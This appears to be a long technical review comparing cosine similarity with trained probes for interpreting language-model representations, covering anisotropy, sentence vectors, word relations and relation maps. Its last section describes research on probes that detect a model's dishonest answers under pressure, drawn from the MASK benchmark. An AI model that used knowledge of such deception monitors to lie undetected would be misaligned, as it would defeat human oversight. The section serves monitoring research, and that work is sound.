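They choose A so that concepts that can vary independently lie at right angles. Gender and language are two such concepts, because "king" can change to "queen" without changing language, or to the French "roi" without changing gender. They estimate AᵀA as the inverse of the output vectors' covariance matrix, which amounts to whitening the vectors, or transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction. After whitening, the equivalent sets of vectors that training could produce differ only by a rotation, so their cosines are the same.

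Whitening makes the cosines well defined, but they may still be wrong. According to Yao and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues object that nearly perpendicular directions are common in high dimensions anyway and that whitening can itself produce them. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in magnitude, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. A nearly right angle between the gender and language directions is therefore weak evidence that the model represents them separately. The evidence would be stronger if related concepts had clearly larger cosines under the same inner product.

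How freely the angles can vary also depends on where in the model a researcher reads the vectors. Attention weights earlier words using the dot product q · k between vectors called queries and keys. In standard attention, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves these dot products unchanged but can change the cosine between two keys, so what the model computes does not determine that cosine. The position encoding in many recent models reduces this freedom but does not remove it. Such changes to queries and keys do not affect the main vectors that pass from layer to layer, which most probes read.

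Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, a method that saves memory on long texts by discarding stored keys according to their cosines with one another. Two models that produce identical text could have different cosines between keys, so KeyDiff could discard the keys for different words in each. KeyDiff may still work well with a given model, and Yao and colleagues do not dispute its performance. They argue that the cosines do not explain what the model is doing.

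Yao and colleagues accept that the cosines in a trained model are facts about that model. But they argue that anyone who draws a broader conclusion should first check that the cosines stay stable across training runs, which few studies do.

### A few dimensions that dominate the cosine

Steck and colleagues derived their results only for linear models, but they expected deep models to have similar or larger problems. Measurements on language models show that a few dimensions can influence the cosine far more than the rest. The first sign was anisotropy, the crowding of a model's vectors into a narrow cone. Researchers often measure it by the average cosine between randomly chosen tokens, which are words or pieces of words in context.

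Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into the contributions of its dimensions. Dimension i contributes

u_i v_i / (|u| |v|)

and the contributions add up to the cosine. They averaged them over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, using four contextual models with 768 dimensions each. They then removed the dimensions that contributed most and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining dimensions could explain.

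| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top dimension | Variation explained without top dimension | Without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |
| Word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 98.7% | 95.4% |

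One dimension in XLNet's last layer averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If two vectors both have 180 in that position and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is about 32,400/32,855, or 0.99.

Cosine similarity can still be useful when the average cosine is high. A dimension with the same large value for every word pushes all the cosines towards 1 but can leave their order intact. For example, adding 40 as a fourth number to the vectors of tiger, zebra and rifle from the first section raises the cosine of tiger and zebra to 0.999 and that of tiger and rifle to 0.990, so zebra is still closer to tiger. The order can change when the large dimension also varies a lot from word to word. The last two columns of the table show that this happens in all four contextual models, where removing one to three dimensions largely changes which token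 pairs count as similar.

Freestone and Karmaker Santu (2024) found in *Word Embeddings Revisited* that Ada-002, one of the models that give even unrelated words a high cosine, still separated related pairs from random ones well. LLaMA-2, whose vectors are also crowded together, struggled with pairs related in meaning. A narrow range of cosines, such as the near-identical ones that some models give different word relations, may therefore hide usable differences.

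The dimensions that dominate the cosine can also have little effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant dimensions changed the predictions very little. The mismatch between a dimension's influence on the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Many of the dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops or to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for pairs of tokens elsewhere.

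There are several simple corrections:

- Subtracting the average vector removes large constant values.
- Standardisation also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so that no dimension varies more than another.
- "All-but-the-top" subtracts the average and then removes the few directions in which the vectors vary most.
- Rank correlation replaces each number in a vector with its rank among the vector's numbers, which limits the influence of extreme values.

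Timkey and van Schijndel tested these corrections against human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs, averaging each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardisation worked best, improving agreement with the ratings in nearly every layer except early layers of BERT. Subtracting the average was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary too much. All-but-the-top failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. After standardisation, late layers matched human ratings about as well as middle layers did, so the apparent loss of word meaning in late layers was largely an effect of measuring with cosine similarity. Cosine similarity does not explain every weak last-layer result, since Tikhomirova and Wulff used trained probes and still never found the last layer to be the best.

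Standardisation also cancels the rescaling in Steck and colleagues' example, because multiplying a dimension by d_j also multiplies its standard deviation by d_j. Undoing a transformation that mixes dimensions requires whitening. But both corrections give every dimension or direction equal weight, including any that contain mostly noise, and both require a representative sample of vectors.

Not every contextual model needs correcting. You reports recent evidence that some larger models have vectors spread almost evenly in all directions, so crowding seems to depend on the architecture and training. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check for whether cosine similarity is reliable for a particular model. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2025) tries to make each axis's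 contribution to the cosine meaningful. It transforms the vectors with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent axes, many of which are interpretable. The contributions then indicate which meanings two words share.

### Two vectors for the same sentence

In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) compared the cosine with trained classifiers more directly. They asked whether a high cosine between two vectors for the same sentence meant that classifiers could read the same things from both. One vector was the average of the sentence's token vectors, and the other was the vector of a special marker that the model places at the start of each sentence. They also tried the vector of a random token. The models were DeBERTa, ELECTRA and multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

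For 1,000 English sentences, the average vector and the marker vector were almost orthogonal in DeBERTa and ELECTRA, and close together in RoBERTa. Nastase and Merlo then trained linear probes on FlashHolmes, a collection of 216 tasks about grammar, meaning, discourse and reasoning. The table gives the mean scores on the three groups of tasks where the choice of vector made the most difference.

| Model | Word forms: average | Word forms: marker | Syntax: average | Syntax: marker | Meaning: average | Meaning: marker |
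|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.752 | 0.705 | 0.463 | 0.449 |
| RoBERTa | 0.667 | 0.339 | 0.723 | 0.435 | 0.468 | 0.386 |
| DeBERTa | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.795 | 0.622 | 0.436 | 0.373 |
| ELECTRA | 0.904 | 0.878 | 0.819 | 0.774 | 0.474 | 0.460 |

Nastase and Merlo conclude that almost orthogonal vectors perform alike in both DeBERTa and ELECTRA, while close vectors perform very differently in RoBERTa. The scores clearly support this for ELECTRA. In DeBERTa, however, the marker vector scores 0.13 lower than the other vector on word forms and 0.17 lower on syntax, and these gaps are too large to call the performance similar. The comparison is also narrower than the total of 216 tasks suggests, since the two vectors have identical scores in every model on about 60 of them. In most of these cases, the probe presumably reads particular words and not the sentence vector.

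RoBERTa's scores may be low because the probes trained poorly. Probes on its marker vector scored between 0.315 and 0.372 on all 19 tasks about word forms. On a balanced yes-or-no task, a probe that always gives the same answer averages 0.333, with an F1 of 0.667 for that answer and 0 for the other. These probes therefore seem to have learned almost nothing, which can happen when the useful differences between vectors are small compared with what all the vectors share. In theory a linear classifier can compensate for any scaling, but a probe trained for a limited time may not learn to do so.

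Another experiment supports this suspicion. Nastase and Merlo used 4,004 sentences with 14 patterns of phrases, such as a singular noun phrase followed by a plural prepositional phrase and a verb phrase. A neural network compressed a sentence's vector to five numbers and used them to produce a vector for another sentence with the same pattern. It then had to pick that sentence out from seven others with different patterns. Nastase and Merlo trained the network on one kind of vector and tested it on the other to find out whether the two kinds encode the patterns in the same way. The table gives the F1 scores.

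| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 0.999 | 0.936 | 0.325 | 0.997 |
| Average | Marker | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.174 | 0.999 |
| Marker | Marker | 0.896 | 0.789 | 0.227 | 0.955 |
| Marker | Average | 0.910 | 0.793 | 0.130 | 0.971 |

In ELECTRA, a network trained on the averages worked almost perfectly on the marker vectors, even though the two kinds of vector are nearly at right angles. It also worked on RoBERTa's marker vectors, which must therefore contain grammatical information that the linear probes had missed. In DeBERTa, the network did poorly even when trained and tested on the same kind of vector, so the experiment can't show whether that model's two vectors encode the patterns in the same way. The sentences follow a few fixed templates, so results might differ on more varied text.

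Nastase and Merlo infer that the models encode linguistic features in complex weighted combinations of dimensions, which the cosine cannot detect. A constant offset between the two kinds of vector would be a simpler explanation. Suppose that averages have the form (10, 0, s) and marker vectors (0, 10, s), where s is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The two vectors for a sentence have a cosine of about 0.01, but a classifier with the weights (0, 0, 1) labels both correctly. Vectors with opposite labels can also have a high cosine, such as 0.98 for (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). Nastase and Merlo report cosines of the original vectors, without subtracting the average for each kind. In this example, that subtraction would raise the cosine between a sentence's two vectors from 0.01 to 1.

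## Synonyms, opposites and categories inside language models

Cosine similarity is particularly unreliable for opposites. "Happy" and "sad" have opposite meanings, but people use both to describe people, feelings and days, so the two words end up with similar vectors. In the invented counts below, "happy" has a cosine of 0.97 with "sad" and only 0.87 with "joyful".

| Word | person | feeling | day | birthday | funeral |
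|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| joyful | 10 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| sad | 30 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

The last two columns separate cheerful words from gloomy ones, and a classifier could learn to rely on them. But recognising opposites also requires comparing the two words. Linear classifiers on static vectors failed to do this for category pairs, because they add up a separate score for each word. For opposites the same kind of sum gives

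score(happy, joyful) + score(sad, gloomy) = score(happy, gloomy) + score(sad, joyful)

If both synonym pairs on the left score below a threshold, at least one pair of opposites on the right does too.

"Animal" is a hypernym of "dog", and "dog" is a hyponym of "animal". The cosine of two fixed vectors is the same in either order, so it cannot distinguish hypernymy from hyponymy. If the model reads both words in one text, the cosine can differ between the two orders, because each word's vector then also depends on the words before it. For example, "animal" gets a different vector when it comes after "dog" than when it comes before it.

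### Five groups of word pairs in three models

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Andor Diera and Ansgar Scherp applied both methods to word relations in Pythia-70M (70 million parameters), GPT-2 (124 million) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They took 1,000 pairs each of synonyms (happy, joyful), antonyms, or opposites (happy, sad), hypernyms (dog, animal) and hyponyms (dog, beagle) from WordNet, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs (dog, table). They trained the classifier on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The training and test pairs shared no words, so the classifier could not succeed by memorizing particular words.

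They put each pair into three sentences, such as "The word A relates to B" and "Consider A and B together". At each layer, they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in the sentence, standardised the result, and trained a logistic regression classifier to choose among the five groups. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives the share of each group that the classifier labelled correctly.

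| Relation | Pythia, best layer | GPT-2, best layer | Llama 3.1, best layer | Llama 3.1, average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Antonyms | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Hypernyms | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Hyponyms | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The best-layer scores are slightly too high because Diera and Scherp chose each relation's best layer by its test score. They call synonyms the hardest relation in all three models, but in Llama synonyms and hypernyms differ by only 0.01 at their best layers, and hypernyms are harder on average across layers. The 0.98 for antonyms does not show how many other pairs the classifier wrongly labeled as antonyms. But the five shares average 0.79 across Llama's layers, so the classifier cannot have given nearly every pair the same label.

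Cosine similarity gave very different results. Diera and Scherp averaged it within the synonym and antonym groups and between groups. In Pythia, the averages differed modestly at the input layer and hardly at all in later layers. In GPT-2 and Llama, the averages for all groups converged towards the same high value, and only a slight difference returned in Llama's last layer. Diera and Scherp conclude that similarity measures are misleading and that only a trained probe can recover the relations.

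### Different inputs for the two methods

The two methods used different vectors, though. The classifier's vectors came from sentences that contained both words, so the model could compare "happy" with "sad" before the classifier received the result. Diera and Scherp computed the cosines from vectors for words without the sentences. A vector for "sad" by itself cannot reflect its relation to "happy", because "happy" is not in the model's input.

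Words without a sentence also tend to have nearly identical vectors for an unrelated reason. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in most layers of GPT-2, the vectors of tokens in first position point in nearly the same direction, whatever the words. A word by itself is in first position unless the software puts a start marker before it. In that case, averaging the marker's vector with the word's would have a similar effect. The problem also occurs in other models. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, put a line break before their prompts in a larger Pythia model and three others to avoid excessively long vectors.

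Another difference is that Diera and Scherp standardised the classifier's inputs but mention no such step for the cosines. Yet standardisation worked best of the corrections that Timkey and van Schijndel tried.

Cosines can also have a usable order even when their averages are nearly identical. Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Lost in Context?*, compared cosines and trained classifiers on words whose senses people had labelled in natural sentences. The table gives average last-layer cosines and the accuracy of two classifiers that decided whether two words have the same sense.

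| Model | Cosine: same word, same sense | Cosine: different words, same sense | Cosine: random words | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 63.5% | 86.0% |
| RoBERTa | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 63.7% | 81.2% |
| XLNet | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 61.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 60.4% | 59.8% |

Even in GPT-2, where all the average cosine similarities are close to 1, synonyms are slightly closer than random words. An AUC would show whether such small gaps are consistent across pairs, but neither study reports one. The linear classifier scored about the same in every model, probably because it received the two vectors joined end to end and could not compare them. The neural network could compare them, and it did well in models with a clear gap in cosine similarity and poorly in XLNet and GPT-2. Wang and Zhang take this as a sign that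 the two methods agree. The network may also have trained badly because the vectors were nearly all alike, a problem that standardisation might have reduced.

Adding a little text can also change the cosines. In BERT, words at the start of a sentence are unusually similar to one another. Wang and Zhang used a cosine threshold to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. When the word came first in both, this method was right only 53.5% of the time. Putting quotation marks around the sentences raised accuracy to 61.9%.

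A fairer comparison would give both methods the same sentences. Each sentence has one averaged vector. After standardising these vectors, a similarity method could compare each one with the centroid of the training sentences for each relation. If that method also failed, its failure would be much stronger evidence about cosine similarity than Diera and Scherp's result.

### What could give opposites away

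The classifier may also have identified opposites by their spelling rather than their meaning. Many antonym pairs in WordNet, such as "happy" and "unhappy", differ only by a prefix like "un-", "in-" or "non-". A classifier could learn that words that differ in this way are very likely to be opposites.

The classifier may also use word class as a clue. WordNet gives hypernyms and hyponyms to nouns and verbs but not to adjectives, so a classifier that recognises an adjective can rule out two of the five answers. Diera and Scherp kept WordNet's overall proportions of nouns, verbs and adjectives (66%, 23% and 11%), but the hypernym and hyponym groups still cannot contain adjectives. They did not test either clue, so it is unclear how much of the 0.98 depends on them.

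They also report no control with random labels. Their "random" group consists of unrelated word pairs, which are correctly labeled as such. Giving every word a random tag, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task, would add little here, because the classifier had never seen the test words and could only guess their tags. It also would not reveal whether the classifier relies on prefixes. Removing pairs with a shared stem and using the same words in synonym and antonym pairs would help more. A classifier that scores each word separately could not then distinguish the two relations, as the equation with "happy" and "gloomy" shows.

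The classifiers' accuracy also depends partly on the wording of the sentences. Diera and Scherp tested the Llama classifiers on a new sentence, "A occurs with B", and on the two words alone. Accuracy averaged over layers and relations fell from 0.72 to 0.47 with the new sentence and to 0.55 with the words alone. At the best layer, accuracy on the words alone was still 0.74, so the classifiers did not need a full sentence to recognise the relations.

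### Reversing the two words

Diera and Scherp tested whether the classifier had learned the direction of category relations by reversing the words in each pair and swapping the labels. For example, dog–beagle is a hyponym pair, and beagle–dog is a hypernym pair. The table gives accuracy at the best layer. In the original order, accuracy for hypernyms and hyponyms is higher than in the earlier test, presumably because this test left out synonyms and antonyms.

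| Original pairs | Pythia: original | Pythia: reversed | GPT-2: original | GPT-2: reversed | Llama 3.1: original | Llama 3.1: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernyms | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Hyponyms | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The classifier evidently learned something about direction from Llama's representations. A classifier that ignored word order would give the same labels after the reversal and get most of the category pairs wrong. The classifier reads an average of token vectors, and the average of two fixed word vectors is the same in either order, so the information about order must come from how the model processes the sentence.

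Diera and Scherp conclude that the models favour hypernymy and represent hyponymy less robustly, but the table does not clearly support this. Reversing a hyponym pair gives a hypernym pair, so if the rows are labelled by the original relation, the low score of 0.65 is for recognising hypernyms. That would fit the main test, in which hypernyms were harder to recognise than hyponyms. The labels in the example sentence for the reversal test are also swapped relative to the dataset, so it is unclear which direction each score describes.

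The asymmetry could also come from how the pairs were chosen. One list might take random words and add a category for each, while the other takes random category words and adds a member. Very general words such as "person" are categories for many words, so they would often come second in the first list but rarely come first in the second. A classifier could learn that hypernym pairs end in a very general word. After reversal, pairs from the first list would start with very general words and be easy to classify. Pairs from the second would end in moderately general words such as "dog", which the classifier might not label as hypernyms. Training on the same pairs in both orders would remove this difference.

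### Switching features on and off

Diera and Scherp also tried to find which parts of the vectors encode the relations. They used sparse autoencoders to split each vector into 32,768 features, few of them active at once, and trained a linear classifier on the features. For each relation, they selected the features with the largest classifier weights (256 in Llama). They added these features to unrelated pairs, or set them to zero in pairs that had the relation.

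| Relation, Llama 3.1 | Rise in share given this label after adding features | Share that lost the correct label after removing features |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Antonyms | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Hypernyms | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Hyponyms | 0.75 | 0.41 |

Changing the same number of random features had less than a tenth of the effect. In Pythia and GPT-2, even changing the selected features had little effect.

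These results mostly describe the classifier. Its score for a relation adds up the features' activations a_j, each multiplied by a weight w_j, so setting a group K of features to zero lowers the score by exactly

Σ w_j a_j, summed over the features j in K

Removing features with large weights will usually change this sum more than removing random ones, whether or not the model uses them. Diera and Scherp ranked features by the size of their weights regardless of sign, so the selected group also includes features that count against the relation, and removing those raises the score. This makes it harder to infer from the last column that hypernymy is spread over many redundant features and hyponymy concentrated in a few. They state that they measured effects on the classifier, not on the model's output. Showing that Llama uses these features would require changing them inside the model and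 checking whether its answers to questions about opposites or categories change.

### Relation maps taken from the model itself

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, did test the model's output. They also found a way to obtain a linear map for a relation without fitting weights to labels. In a prompt such as "The opposite of hot is", let s be the vector for "hot" at some middle layer and F(s) the final vector from which the model predicts the next word. For vectors near a starting point s₀,

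F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀)

W is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that record how much each number in F(s) changes when a number in s changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and the constant b = F(s₀) − Ws₀ over eight examples of the relation. They then used the map

R(s) = βWs + b

The factor β corrects for the fact that W underestimates the changes. It was 2.25 for GPT-J, their main model.

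The map is faithful if its top word matches the model's. To test whether it also describes how the model gets its answer, they used it in reverse. If o is the final vector for the current answer and o′ the one for a different answer, they changed s by

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

and checked whether the model then gave the new answer. In practice they used an approximate inverse that ignores directions in which W has little effect. The table gives results for five of the 47 relations in GPT-J, using only examples that the model answered correctly.

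| Relation | Different answers in the dataset | Map agrees with model | Edit changes model's answer as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative of an adjective | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Category of an object | 10 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Opposite of an adjective | 95 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Head of a company | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

In one respect, the result for opposites is better evidence than Diera and Scherp's antonym score. All 95 answers begin with different tokens, so the map could not have scored 0.69 by predicting a common prefix. The higher score for categories is less impressive because there are only ten possible answers.

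The successful edits show that the model uses the vector it was given for "hot", but not that it represents "opposite of" as a separate relation, because Δs is meant to make one word's vector resemble another's. If the vector for "hot" becomes more like the one for "big", the model will answer "small". The 47 relations also don't include synonyms, so the study does not test whether the model distinguishes synonyms from opposites.

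The map outperformed both linear regression trained on the same eight examples and a plain offset, which adds the average difference between output and input to s, much like vector arithmetic for analogies. With so few examples, the model's derivatives evidently provide information missing from the labels.

With thousands of training examples, the ranking changes, and trained probes do better than maps made from derivatives. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict how a model would answer a question about a sentence, using a vector computed without the question. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1, the probe matched the model's answers with an F1 of 0.98 for the language of the sentence and 0.88 for whether it expressed an opinion. When the vectors were assigned to the wrong sentences, the scores were 0.05 and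 0.47. Maps made from derivatives came close to the trained probe only for whether a statement is true. The comparison is not quite fair, because those maps used far fewer examples and a different prompt. The study also covers sentences, not pairs of words. Still, it shows that a relation can have a good linear map even when the derivative method fails to find one. The low score for heads of companies is therefore weak evidence that GPT-J stores them in a nonlinear form.

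### What the maps represent

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, trained such maps on correct answers and applied each one to all the other relations. Maps often worked for relations they had not been trained on. The maps for the typical gender of an occupation, of a university degree and of a character trait were interchangeable, with scores of around 0.65. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than specific relations. LRCos similarly found capitals by recognising capitals in general.

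The gender result could have a simpler explanation. There are only two possible answers, so a map that always gave the more common one might also score around 0.65 on all three relations. The maps for opposites are more informative. The map for adjectives also worked for nouns and vice versa, but neither worked for unrelated relations. Opposites have so many different answers that the maps couldn't do this by always giving the same answer or by using only a broad property of the first word. The two maps must share some way of getting from a word to its opposite, although it could be as simple as finding a particular kind of near neighbour.

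The trained maps did worse on new examples. Christ and colleagues compressed the maps for 79 relations into one small set of shared weights, which scored 0.42 on average for words outside the training data. Always giving a relation's most common answer scored 0.30.

Rohweder and colleagues found that how well a map works depends largely on the subject and less on the relation. They computed derivatives for the general prompt "X is known for" in OLMo-3-7B and used the result to rank the most likely words for each subject. The higher the answer to a specific question ranked, the better the map for that relation tended to work. The correlation across 28 relations was 0.74, and it was between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models.

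They also split each map into a constant part and a part that depends on the subject, and swapped the subject part between relations. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The complete map for capitals gave the right answer for 12 of them. With the subject part from the map for largest cities, it still gave 12 capitals, while the constant alone gave none. The constant apparently selects the kind of answer, and the subject part supplies information about the country that is much the same for both questions. This again resembles how the averaged offset and LRCos combine a class of answers with closeness to the source word.

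It is unknown whether this also holds for opposites. Rohweder and colleagues left out relations between words because "hot is known for" is an odd prompt. They also warn that judging answers by their first token can inflate scores. When asked where people had studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map that predicts that word is scored as correct even if it doesn't identify the university.

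### Similarity as confusion between words

Training can also produce a similarity measure. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Word Similarity*, propose one called Word Confusion. They collect sentences that contain each word on a list, compute BERT's vectors for those words, and train a logistic regression classifier to identify the word from its vector. This needs no human labels. The similarity of a word with vector e to a word w on the list is the probability that the classifier takes it for w:

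P(w | e) = exp(u_w · e + b_w) / Σ exp(u_v · e + b_v)

u_w and b_w are the learned weights and constant for w, and the sum runs over all words v on the list. If the list is red, green and blue, the classifier will probably classify "burgundy" as "red". When the word being classified is on the list, Zhou and colleagues ignore its probability and use those of the other words.

They compared the measure with human ratings of word pairs. The table gives rank correlations.

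| Ratings | Cosine | Word Confusion |
|---|---|---|
| MEN (relatedness) | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| WordSim353 (association) | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| SimLex (similarity in the sense of synonymy) | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Both methods do worst on SimLex, where people gave opposites such as "old" and "new" low similarity scores. Word Confusion improves on cosine there by only 0.05, the smallest of the three gains. Its training gives no reason to expect a larger gain, because the classifier learns to tell "happy" from both "sad" and "joyful" without being trained to treat "joyful" as more similar.

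Zhou and colleagues also used Word Confusion to sort words into two classes, such as positive and negative, after training it on a few typical words for each. Its average F1 over five tasks was 0.86. They report 0.80 for cosine, averaged over three ways of using it. Taking the best of the three for each task raises cosine's average to 0.85, though this favours cosine a little. Cosine then scores higher on three of the five tasks, and most of Word Confusion's remaining advantage comes from classifying Italian nouns by grammatical gender, where it scores 0.93 and cosine 0.80. Zhou and colleagues did not standardise BERT's vectors before taking cosines, and they acknowledge that doing so might have improved the results.

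Unlike cosine similarity, Word Confusion can give different scores in the two directions. It classifies "cat" as "animal" with a higher probability than "animal" as "cat", which agrees with how people judge similarity. But which score is higher may depend on the other words on the list. Suppose "animal" is equally close to "cat", "dog", "horse" and "cow", while "cat" is close only to "animal" and "dog". The probability of classifying "animal" as "cat" will then be about 0.25, and that of classifying "cat" as "animal" about 0.5, even if the underlying similarity is the same both ways. If "dog", "horse" and "cow" were not on the list, the difference would disappear.

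## Detecting spam and dishonesty from a model's activations

AI safety researchers want to use a model's internal vectors, called activations, to detect when the model is deceiving someone. They may have thousands of examples of normal behaviour but only a handful of confirmed deception. That gives a classifier with thousands of weights little to learn from, so a cosine score, which has no fitted weights, might do comparatively well. Tyagi and Heimersheim included a cosine score when they compared probes trained on as few as one positive example.

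### The probes and the data

One task is to recognise spam in the Enron-Spam email collection from the activations after layer 20 of Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters. This task was repeated on Qwen3 models of various sizes. The other task is to recognise dishonest answers by Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, from its activations after layer 50. These examples come from MASK, a benchmark that uses neutral questions, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed, to find out what a model believes. Another prompt then puts pressure on the model to say something else, for example because the user's boss insists on a wrong year.

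A model produces one activation vector a_s for each token s. Three of the four kinds of probe first combine these into a single vector x, by averaging them, taking the largest value in each position, using only the last token, or computing a weighted average. The probes then work as follows:

- The cosine method uses the two-centroid score, cos(x, c⁺) − cos(x, c⁻).
- The linear probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights.
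- The sparse-feature probe splits the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, keeps the 1,024 whose averages differ most between the classes, and fits a logistic regression to those.
- The attention probe learns one vector, θ_q, that decides how much each token counts, and another, θ_v, that scores it:

score = Σ w_s (θ_v · a_s), where w_s = exp(θ_q · a_s) / Σ exp(θ_q · a_t)

Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only examples where the model knows the right answer, because a model that is mistaken is not being dishonest. For MASK, they kept the questions that Llama answered correctly when it was not pressured. For spam, they asked the model whether each email was spam and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". They kept a spam email only if "Yes" scored higher, and an ordinary email only if "No" did.

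The spam filter makes the results hard to interpret. On the emails that remain, the model's preference for "Yes" or "No" separates the classes perfectly, with an AUC of 1, so no probe can beat asking the model. The test measures how many labelled examples a probe needs to recover an answer the model would give anyway. The MASK filter doesn't have this problem, because it checks what the model believes, not whether its later answer is honest.

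### Extra negatives and synthetic positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim trained each probe both with as many negative examples as positive ones and with a large fixed number of negatives (1,750 emails or 340 MASK answers). They also tested the email probes on SMS messages, which were not in the training data. The table shows the average change from using the extra negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUC. Recall is the share of positives a probe detects when it wrongly flags 1% of the negatives.

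| Test data | Positive examples | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| SMS messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives raise AUC when positives are very scarce, but the gain nearly disappears with 50 or more positives. Recall on MASK doesn't follow this pattern. Recall on SMS messages falls in both ranges, perhaps because the probes learn more about what ordinary office email looks like, which helps little with text messages.

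These averages don't show how the cosine method compares with the trained probes. Tyagi and Heimersheim plot each method separately, but their text and tables don't rank the cosine method in either range of positive examples or on the SMS messages. Their study is much better evidence about extra negative examples than about cosine similarity. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, found no consistent overall advantage for sparse features across 113 datasets.

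Tyagi and Heimersheim do single out the cosine method in an experiment where OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote additional spam emails based on one to ten real ones. Doubling the number of spam examples this way raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. With more synthetic emails, the linear probes stopped improving and the cosine method became much worse, while the sparse-feature probes kept improving even at ten or twenty times the original number.

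Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the synthetic emails were too similar to one another and shifted the centroid. At twenty times the original number, 95% of the positive centroid comes from synthetic emails. The list of dangerous words with too many weapons caused the same problem, and logistic regression was again less affected.

### Cosine neighbours against a classifier on personas

In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) score both methods on the same activations, with plenty of labelled examples. They generated conversations with 30 invented characters in three chat models of seven to eight billion parameters, then tried to identify the character from the activations. Their cosine method uses the ten nearest training examples and gives closer ones more weight. The table shows the AUC for each method.

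| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine, all dimensions | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine, 10 dimensions taken from the classifier's weights | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine, 10 dimensions with the most variation | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

Cosine similarity recovers more than half of the gap when a classifier chooses the dimensions. Much of its shortfall evidently comes from the thousands of other dimensions, which carry little information about the character but count just as much in the cosine. Choosing the dimensions that vary most instead makes cosine similarity perform slightly worse.

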